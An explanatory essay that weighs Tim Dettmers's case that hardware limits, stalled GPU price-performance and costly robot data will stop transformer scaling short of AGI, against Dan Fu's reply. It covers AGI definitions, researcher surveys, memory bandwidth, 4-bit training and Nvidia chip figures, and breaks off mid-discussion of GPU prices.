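# Will scaling transformers fall short of AGI? The case from computing limits, GPU performance and robot data

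## The argument and the main reply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do everything humans can. It has no agreed test, and people disagree about whether "everything" includes physical work such as nursing, plumbing or cooking. In recent years the leading developers have made their systems more capable largely by scaling, which means training bigger neural networks on more data with more computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, calls the question of whether scaling can reach AGI "arguably the central disagreement" in the field.

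Most people who doubt that scaling transformers will lead to AGI point to what the models lack. Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running large models with less hardware, instead based his argument on the limits of computer hardware in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025. Within a week, Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, replied with "Yes, AGI Can Happen".

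### Transformers, GPUs and scaling laws

Most current AI models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an input into a prediction. It processes text as short pieces called tokens, alternating between computing on each token separately and using attention to pool information from the rest of the input. Attention lets the model link a pronoun to a name twenty lines earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts unseen text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. A later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), rewards the model for good results on tasks.

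A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with fractions. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs on GPUs, chips that do many operations in parallel. Real workloads reach only part of a GPU's peak speed, and that fraction is called utilization (in training, often "model FLOP utilization" or MFU). At 20% utilization, one GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 950 years to train this model, and 10,000 of them would take about 35 days. At 40% utilization, training would take half as long.

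A chip's performance depends on its precision, memory and interconnect as well as its arithmetic speed. Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number (16, 8 or 4). Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and means less data to move, but it can reduce accuracy. A figure for price-performance, the computing work that a dollar buys, therefore means little without the precision. Processors running large models also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Because these models need more than one GPU, performance depends heavily on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips.

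A model's loss is its error on data it has not seen, and lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some measure of skill, to compute, model size or data. One common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α come from fitting the curve to experiments. With an exponent α of 0.05, an illustrative value, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

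### Dettmers's six premises

Dettmers accepts scaling laws and expects bigger models to be better, but he objects to the cost of scaling. His essay covers many topics, but its case against AGI rests on six premises.

1. Computation is physical, and moving data is the costly part. To compute anything useful, a machine has to bring distant information to one place and combine it there. Smaller transistors keep making the combining cheaper, while the cost of movement, Dettmers holds, grows with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, the small memory on the processor itself. All its levels use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because they lie further from the core. Designers already give almost the whole area of a chip to memory, and a chip with vastly more arithmetic would sit idle for want of data. The transformer does local computation and global pooling in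 about the simplest way there is, so he considers it close to the physical optimum. That closes off one escape, a much better architecture.

2. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Every further step of the same size costs a multiple of the one before. Physical resources take up room and get in each other's way, and ideas in a mature field overlap with the ideas already there. State-space models, a rival to attention, look to Dettmers like another answer to the same problem, with little left to gain. He finds the pattern at its clearest in particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled out theories.

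3. GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, by his account, manufacturers have added features that each help only once: 16-bit precision, circuits specialized for matrix multiplication, HBM, hardware for moving data on the chip, then 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Dettmers has published on which low-precision formats work best, and he thinks that anything further will trade memory against speed. Better arrangements of chips within racks and data centers still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

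4. One year of scaling remains, maybe two. As long as GPUs improved exponentially, they cancelled the exponential appetite of scaling laws, and developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. Now the costs themselves grow exponentially, until further growth becomes physically infeasible.

5. AGI must include physical work. A system that can do "all things human" has to work in the physical world, which Dettmers calls the largest economic sector. He complains that people in the Bay Area leave physical tasks out when he asks them to define the term.

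6. Robot data is too expensive. Robot learning, he says, follows scaling laws much like those of language models, but nobody can download movements the way developers download text. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control to record each example. The physical world is also too complex in its details.

The fourth premise follows from the two before it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a skill score rises by one point whenever training compute grows tenfold, and the last point cost $100 million. If chips do ten times as much work per dollar by the next attempt, the next point also costs $100 million, and this can continue for as long as chips improve. If work per dollar stops improving, the next three points cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The two after that cost $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and nobody can pay $10 trillion, even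 if the training is physically possible.

The list contains two separate arguments. The first is that scaling will end around 2027 because of the physics of chips, the exponential resources needed for progress and stalled GPU performance. The second is that the definition of AGI and the price of robot data rule out AGI, and would do so even if GPUs doubled in value every year. The first argument rules out AGI only if models still fall short of it when scaling stops. Dettmers offers little support for that assumption beyond remarking that the gains of 2025 were unimpressive and that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. A reader could accept all his claims about hardware and still think that two more years of scaling are enough to reach AGI.

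The argument from robots also has a weakness. Besides citing the cost of data, Dettmers argues that most of the robot tasks still unsolved are not worth solving. He says that factories already have specialized machines, that there is little need for a robot to sew sleeves onto T-shirts, and that he can unload his own dishwasher in two minutes. This may be a good reason to expect few household robots, but it is no reason to think that a general robot is impossible, and he defines AGI by what a machine can do.

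Dettmers also applies his argument to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which is usually expected to come from an AI improving itself in an accelerating loop. He argues that such a system would face the same exponentially growing need for resources as everyone else, and that even great intelligence would not much speed up the development, testing and manufacture of new memory chips. He concludes that it would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the limits of its abilities.

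### Fu's reply

Fu leads the work on kernels at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) sets out his case in three points.

1. Developers badly underuse the chips they have. State-of-the-art training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often reach only about 20% utilization. In inference, the running of a finished model, the figure is often in single digits. Designing software and hardware together, and training at 4-bit precision, could recover much of the rest.

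2. Models lag behind the hardware. The models on offer in December 2025 had learned on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs of the newest generation had yet to show their effect, so the quality of the models on sale was a poor guide to what the hardware could produce.

3. Models already do useful work. Fu's example is his own trade, in which models write high-performance GPU kernels under human guidance.

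An identity from Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, helps to place these points:

intelligence per dollar = (intelligence per FLOP) × (FLOP per dollar)

Dettmers thinks both factors on the right are nearly exhausted, the first because the transformer is close to optimal and the second because GPUs have peaked. Fu disputes the second point. The FLOP a dollar buys equal the chip's peak output per dollar times utilization, and a utilization of 0.2 leaves room for improvement.

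Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, and no real workload reaches 100%. In the example above, a point that would have cost $1 billion would cost $200 million, but the point after it would still cost ten times as much. Better utilization is therefore like one of Dettmers's one-off features, because it postpones the end of scaling but leaves the exponential rise in cost in place. The same is true of newer chips, unless they keep improving with each generation, which Dettmers denies. Inference utilization is in the low single digits, which leaves more room for improvement on paper, though mainly for making models cheaper to use. Some of that gain reaches training through RL, where a model has to produce many answers.

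Fu has a good answer to "one year, maybe two" but a weaker one to the claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. He may not need a stronger one, because his title claims only that AGI *can* happen, which is much easier to defend than Dettmers's claim that it *will not*. Usefulness is a lower standard than generality, and Dettmers never denied that AI could be useful. None of the three points is about robots.

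Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and according to the show notes they agreed on a good deal. Both thought AI's impact would come from wide use, and both urged listeners to work with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Fu said agents had crossed a threshold even on kernels, the "final boss" of programming, and Dettmers warned that people who didn't use agents would be left behind.

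By the autumn Dettmers had gone further, reporting in *dlab Open Source Week* (2026) that with agents a year of research work now takes weeks and sometimes days. His lab had compressed one language model to 1.5 bits per parameter, about a tenth of the memory it needs at 16 bits, and an agent had tuned the kernels that run it. He reads results like these as good news for small labs, in line with his essay's warning that big data centers become a liability once software improves faster than scale does. The results also fit Fu's picture rather well, because they show large gains still being found on chips that people already own, at least for running models.

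### Three different claims about scaling

"Scaling won't get us to AGI" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The claim that scaling will fall short can mean that scaling will stop. Dettmers's reason is the cost of compute. Another reason is a shortage of data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A recent assessment from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, covered by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, also found that scaling is hitting limits. The claim that scaling will stop is the easiest to check because it comes with dates. If training compute keeps growing through 2027 and models keep improving as a result, Dettmers's version of the claim is wrong.

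The claim that scaling will fall short can also mean that scaling will continue but models will still lack some ability that size does not supply. Critics usually name causal reasoning or a model of how the world works. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a reporter in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) recounted. The computer scientist John Hennessy made the same judgement on a slide in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), next to a note that demand for compute was growing fourfold a year, about twice as fast as GPUs. A stronger version of the claim is that current models also lack the ability to invent the architecture that would succeed. This version matters because the obvious reply to LeCun is that scaled-up models might do the missing research themselves. However much compute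 grows, only a scaled model that shows the missing ability would refute a claim of this kind, so its defenders should state clearly which ability they mean.

The claim that scaling will fall short of AGI can also mean that scaling will suffice for mental work but not for physical work. Dettmers doesn't say this, since he expects mental progress to stall too, but this part of his case would still stand if he were wrong about GPUs and right about robot data. Forecasters already treat the two kinds of work separately. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. But he expected AI to fold laundry at roughly human speed within about a year.

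Fu's reply addresses only the claim that scaling will stop. If LeCun is right, running a cluster five times more efficiently would not raise the limit on what the models can do, and they would just reach it sooner.

### What counts as AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition that excludes physical abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits cognition into ten parts, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision and speed, and gives each 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not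 "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

*A Definition of AGI* chose to leave out physical abilities, though the theory it builds on would have allowed it to include them. Its ten parts come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts that a standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has sixteen broad abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities and psychomotor speed. McGrew also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Adding those four abilities at equal weight would lower the score of an AI with no body and full marks on the present ten parts from 100% to 71%.

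OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and leaves open whether physical work counts. Even if it does, a system that can't do physical work could meet the definition if such work makes up less than half of the economy. Dettmers calls physical work the largest sector of the economy, but the largest sector can still be less than half of the whole.

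Imagine an AI that does any desk job as well as a good professional and cannot work in a kitchen. The definitions sort it like this:

| Definition | Physical work | Is the desk-bound AI AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out | Yes, if it passes all ten parts |
| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Depends on the share of valuable work done at desks |
| Dettmers | Required | No |

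Everyone in the table could agree on the facts about chips, data and robots and still disagree about whether scaling will reach AGI, because they define AGI differently. Under Dettmers's definition, the price of robot data alone can determine the answer, and GPU performance affects only the timing. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, robot data is irrelevant, and the answer depends on whether scaling lasts and whether it can supply abilities such as long-term memory.

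Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under definitions based on task performance. It did not pass under those based on a psychological profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labor. One person chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results carry less weight than the disagreement among them. Companies also treat the term differently in public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has declared twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling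 GPUs*. OpenAI now gives the term less prominence, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### How many researchers doubt scaling

The figure sceptics cite most comes from a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

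The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so researchers at the companies doing the scaling were a small minority at most. Respondents chose which topics to answer (31% answered the questions on embodied AI and just over 55% those on reasoning), so the 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 answers.

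The wording is also broad. It covers all current AI approaches, though most retellings mention only language models, and it doesn't separate the reasons for doubt. A respondent who expected money to run out, one who thought neural networks cannot reason properly and one who had robots in mind would all have given the same answer. The last group may not be tiny, since 75% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. The survey does show that doubt about scaling was the common view among academics in early 2025, but not how many of them would accept Dettmers's premises.

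Newer evidence on opinion is more limited. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can hold that view about what ought to happen whatever they think scaling will achieve.

Comparing researchers' forecasts with later progress is a better check on the 2025 figure. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Their forecasts were still more accurate than those of the general public and of forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility,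 so he has a stake in the result, though he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow as well. His comparison covers only the speed of progress, and fast progress could still stop short of AGI, but it does suggest giving somewhat less weight to researchers' pessimism from that period.

Forecasts also vary widely with the definition used. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which sounds nearly the same.

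## Physical limits on chips: what theory says

Dettmers's argument starts from physics, where the evidence is firmer than in a survey of researchers. Engineers know fairly well how much energy a chip uses to move or multiply a number, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. These figures support most of what Dettmers says about moving data, but not the dates he attaches to it.

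### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire needs about as much charge as before. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found that the capacitance of chip wiring (the charge it takes per volt) stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Arithmetic therefore now takes little energy compared with fetching the numbers for it.

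Their list of typical costs has about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one operation on 16-bit numbers, 0.6 for sending a single bit across a chip and 5 for reading a single bit from main memory. For a whole 16-bit number, that gives:

| Step | Picojoules | Relative to one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving the number across the chip | 9.6 | about 64 |
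| Reading the number from main memory | 80 | about 530 |

In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) put the last gap at a factor of roughly 1,000, using figures from a much older generation of chips.

Moving data farther also takes more time. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock tick of Nvidia's H100 GPU, and signals in wires are slower. Dettmers's example of the cache levels is sound, because on a flat chip a cache that holds four times as much needs four times the area, so its far corner is about twice as far away. But his rule that the time and energy needed to move data grow with the square of the distance is too simple. Energy grows in proportion to distance. The delay of a bare wire does grow with the square, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance, but designers avoid most of this by placing amplifying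 circuits along the wire.

Main memory is on separate chips from the processor, and its speed has not kept up with processor speed. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee called this problem the "memory wall". Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, memory limits the program's speed, and a faster processor doesn't help. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second, rose about 100-fold. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) held the number format fixed at 64 bits and found a smaller gap, with arithmetic speed up 80-fold and bandwidth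 up 17-fold from 2012 to 2022. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening.

### Operations per byte

Whether memory holds a chip back depends on how much work the program does with each byte it reads. Engineers express this as

speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the program performs per byte.

The H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its five stacks of memory deliver at most about 4.1 trillion bytes per second, so a program has to perform at least about 240 operations on every byte to keep the arithmetic units busy.

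A model that writes text for one user falls far short of that. To produce a token, the chip performs two operations per parameter, multiplying it by a number and adding the result to a sum. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip performs one operation per byte. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 16 gigabytes of parameters. The H100 needs about 3.9 milliseconds to read them and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

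Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds, still less than the reading, so the other 99 users add almost no time, counting only the time to read the parameters and do the arithmetic. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) gives thresholds of about 60 and 200 simultaneous requests for two consumer GPUs. Below those thresholds, the time needed to load the parameters determines the speed.

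The gain has a limit, because attention also needs stored results for every earlier token in a conversation, and this key-value cache is different for each user. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for Llama 3 8B takes 0.54 gigabytes at a length of 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes at 128,000, more than the model itself. Thirty users with 4,000-token conversations double the amount of data the chip has to read. The chip then generates about 15 times as much text as for one user, with its arithmetic units busy about 6% of the time. Adding users until the memory is full raises that to only about 10%. Fu's single-digit utilization figures for inference therefore come partly from the way transformers generate text, and better software cannot recover all of the unused capacity.

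The memory wall mainly limits running models and reinforcement learning, which has to generate a great deal of text. Pretraining largely avoids it because the model processes thousands of known tokens together, so the chip uses each parameter many times for each read from memory.

Engineers also have ways to ease the memory bottleneck. Ma and Patterson describe placing processors next to the memory, which could give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Putting the processor in the bottom layer of a memory stack would cut power two- to threefold, though such stacks are hard to cool. Gains of this size fit Dettmers's picture of one-off features, but the industry had not yet used them up when he wrote.

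### Why cutting precision runs out

Lower precision has been useful because each halving of the bits doubles how many numbers a chip can read per second and, on suitable hardware, roughly doubles its operations per second. But starting from 16 bits, only four halvings are possible before reaching a single bit. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and a 2-bit number has four.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments to find the best way to use a fixed amount of memory, which might hold 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 60 billion at 4 bits. They took trained models from five families, with between 19 million and 176 billion parameters, rounded the parameters to as few as 3 bits without further training, and tested the models on four sets of language tasks. For a given amount of memory, using more parameters with fewer bits each gave better results from 16 bits down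 to 4. At 3 bits the trend reversed, and the largest models in two of the families performed almost at chance. The only exception to the reversal was a 176-billion-parameter model that did very slightly better at 3 bits.

They also found that dividing the parameters into small blocks, each with its own scaling factor, improves accuracy almost as much as a fifth bit would, but adds only about a quarter of a bit per parameter. According to Dettmers, Nvidia built these findings into its Blackwell GPUs. He left the field in August 2024, partly because he thought research on precision was reaching diminishing returns.

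The 4-bit floor applies to models not trained for low precision. Training that accounts for rounding lowers the memory floor. In *ParetoQ* (2025), a 2-bit model with a billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher than a 4-bit model with 600 million, despite taking up less space. But *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) puts the benefit of going from 4-bit to 1-bit parameters at only about a factor of two.

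Faster arithmetic is harder to get, because the chip has to round the intermediate results as well as the parameters. When both are rounded, *Compression Scaling Laws* found no advantage in going below 4 bits if speed rises only in proportion to the bits saved, as it does on current hardware. *QuEST* (2025) also found 4 bits close to the best choice for realistic amounts of training data, and *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the best choice was between 4 and 8 bits.

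Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, offer a formula that shows why the gain fades. They fitted it to 465 small training runs, in which a model with rounded parameters behaved like a smaller model:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

Here N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant estimated from experiments. If γ is set to 2 as an illustration, a model keeps 98% of its effective size at 8 bits, 86% at 4, 63% at 2 and 39% at 1, so the later halvings reduce it more than the first. If the chip also rounds the intermediate results and the key-value cache, the remaining fractions multiply. With the same γ for all three, 65% remains at 4 bits and 25% at 2.

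Training at 4 bits is harder than running a finished model at 4 bits, because small errors in the updates can build up over a long run, but it now works at large scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in its own 4-bit format. At three points in the run, Nvidia's researchers copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This test takes less compute than a second full run at 16 bits, but it may miss damage that a late switch cannot undo.

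The method still depends on keeping some of the network at higher precision. Nvidia did this for the last 15% and several other parts. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tried a refined recipe with every layer at 4 bits, and an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% at 16 bits, the same model finished a trillion tokens with a loss gap just under 1.2%, and a 30-billion-parameter model finished with a gap of about 0.8%. The researchers write that there is "still no definitive solution". In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the gap for another 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.87% to about 4%, depending on the method.

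With the illustrative scaling exponent of 0.05 from the introduction, a developer would need at least 8% more compute to make up for a loss 0.4% higher, and at least 27% more for a loss 1.2% higher. This is a good trade, because the arithmetic can run up to four times as fast as at 16 bits. Finished models also lose little performance. The 4-bit version of a model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) matched the 16-bit version on a test of fixing software bugs, at 52.2%, but dropped from 24.4% to 22.1% on a test of work in a computer terminal.

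Dettmers is probably right that lowering precision below 4 bits would improve GPU performance little. But when he listed 4-bit precision among the GPU features whose gains were already exhausted, developers had barely begun to train large models with it.

### How far transistors can still improve

Landauer's principle sets the best-known lower limit on the energy used in computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes at least 30,000 times as much. A real device could never run at this minimum because thermal noise would flip its bits. Reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times the minimum.

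Ho and colleagues wanted a more realistic limit for the technology that nearly all processors use today, known as CMOS. They split the energy of one operation into a part for transistors and a part for wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance per unit of wire, L is the average length of a wire, W is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. The analysis draws many random combinations of these quantities from plausible ranges, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts.

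The middle estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16 bits, that is about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is wide, and Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold.

This estimate could be too low, because it leaves out optical chips, computing inside memory, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so isn't bound by Landauer's floor. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows about a millionfold improvement for technology that approaches the floor. The estimate could also be too high for AI. To get an upper bound, Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and left out the movement of data to and from main memory, which Dettmers stresses. Even if arithmetic improved 200-fold, supplying it with data could remain a problem.

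### Is the transformer close to optimal?

Dettmers does not give a measure of optimality or prove a bound to support his claim that the transformer is "close to physically optimal". Another architecture that does the same job with less data movement could therefore undermine the claim.

Attention's key-value cache grows with every token, so it is an obvious place to look for savings. Some methods shrink the cache but leave the transformer basically intact. In many models, groups of attention units now share one set of stored results. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version, which Patel and Singh say shrinks the cache about tenfold with no loss of quality. State-space models go further and replace the cache with a fixed-size summary that they update at each token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text becomes. However, the summary can lose details that attention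 would have found.

The best results so far come from combining state-space layers with attention. One of the models that Agrusa and colleagues trained has 24 layers of Mamba, a state-space design, and only 4 of attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is also a hybrid, and Nvidia reports that it generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three leading open models of similar accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Nvidia ran its own model on different software from the others, and the models differ in size and in other techniques for increasing speed. The plain transformer was evidently not optimal for writing long texts, but a defender of Dettmers could fairly call it "close", since the improvement was a few-fold and the winning design still contains attention.

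The word "physically" is also a problem because the transformer's lead may partly reflect the chips that exist. Gholami and colleagues point out that chipmakers have concentrated on peak arithmetic speed, which makes it hard to explore designs that depend on memory bandwidth. A new architecture could also improve how much a model learns from a given amount of compute, which can't be inferred from how efficiently it moves data.

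### Dettmers's earlier forecasts

Dettmers has predicted limits before. In 2015 he estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second, far beyond any computer of the time. About five years later, posting on the forum LessWrong as tim_dettmers, he wrote that AGI would be physically impossible with classical computers because they would reach the limits set by heat, the size of atoms and the speed of light "within a couple of years". Models would then "not improve much further". He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. He thought only quantum computers might change this, around 2035 to 2037.

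Other commenters replied that people had often wrongly predicted the end of progress in chips. They added that physical limits on a chip's performance don't limit how cheaply a factory can make it. Another objection was that the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing intelligence needs, because evolution had to build one that runs on 20 watts and fits through a birth canal. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also rejects the idea that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of compute and electricity.

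Dettmers's prediction about models was wrong. Models have improved enormously since then, and he now relies on them for much of his work. Two of his hardware predictions were also wrong. He expected the industry to switch to chips the size of a silicon wafer, but language models outgrew the memory on such chips. Ma and Patterson report that Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, had to add external memory. He also considered stacked memory barely worth manufacturing, but it is now standard in AI GPUs, in stacks of up to 16 layers, though its price per gigabyte has been rising.

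Dettmers's estimate that chips had about two orders of magnitude of improvement left has held up better and was roughly right, at least for single chips. Ho and colleagues later estimated nearly the same room for improvement in energy efficiency, starting from a newer chip. By Ma and Patterson's figures, memory bandwidth per GPU has grown only about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to its Rubin generation of 2026. But Dettmers was wrong about how soon the industry would use up the remaining room, and about how much models could gain in the meantime.

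His definition of AGI has also changed. On LessWrong he defined it as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes, and he did not mention physical work. He conceded that if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would largely agree with a colleague's more optimistic forecast.

### From a limit to a date

When chips will reach a physical limit depends on how fast engineers are approaching it. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU energy efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, from 2023 to the mid-2040s. Their wider range of 50- to 1,000-fold gives dates from about 2038 to 2050. To reach a 200-fold improvement by the end of 2027, efficiency would have had to double every six or seven months from 2023.

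A forecast based on a physical limit can also get the date badly wrong when people find a way around the assumption behind it. *The Transistor Cliff*, which Constantin wrote when GPT-4 was new, considers a scenario in which memory bandwidth stays on its old trend and limits training. In that scenario, compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and a model worthy of the name GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Constantin had presented the scenario as one possibility and had named faster memory and more efficient attention as ways around the limit, and developers used both.

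Ho and colleagues calculate that a year-long training run could reach about 10³⁵ operations if it used today's kind of transistor at its estimated limit and consumed as much energy as the world used in 2021. That is roughly ten billion times the compute used to train GPT-4, so this limit is too high to determine whether scaling will stop in 2027.

Costs can stop falling long before then. Constantin cites one industry estimate that the price of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, although transistors kept shrinking. Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked around 2018 is also about performance per cost, and it can be tested only against the record of actual chips and their prices.

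## GPU price and performance since 2018

Most of the money spent on AI hardware goes to Nvidia's chips, so their prices and speeds are the best test of Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a dollar now buys about five times as much 16-bit arithmetic as it did then, and about 45 times as much if each chip runs at its lowest precision. But 16-bit performance per dollar seems to have stopped improving with the chips of 2024.

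### Nvidia's chips from V100 to Rubin

Speeds in the table are peak rates in trillions of operations per second. GB200 and GB300 are two versions of the Blackwell generation, and their figures are per GPU.

| Chip | Year | Price | Power (W) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | ~$10,000 | 300 | 32 | 0.9 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | ~$12,000 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 | 312 | – | – |
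| H100 | 2022 | ~$30,000 | 700 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| GB200 | 2024 | ~$37,000 | 1,200 | 192 | 8 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | ~$43,000 | 1,400 | 288 | 8 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | ~$62,000 | 1,800–2,300 | 288 | 22 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so the table uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI for the A100 through the GB300. These are based on press reports, analysts and company statements, and their ranges are fairly wide, for example $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. The V100 figure is a rough price for a single card. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts the capital cost per Rubin GPU about 45% above that of the GB300. The table applies that increase to the GB300's price, which assumes that the prices of the chip and the rest of the server rose at the same rate.

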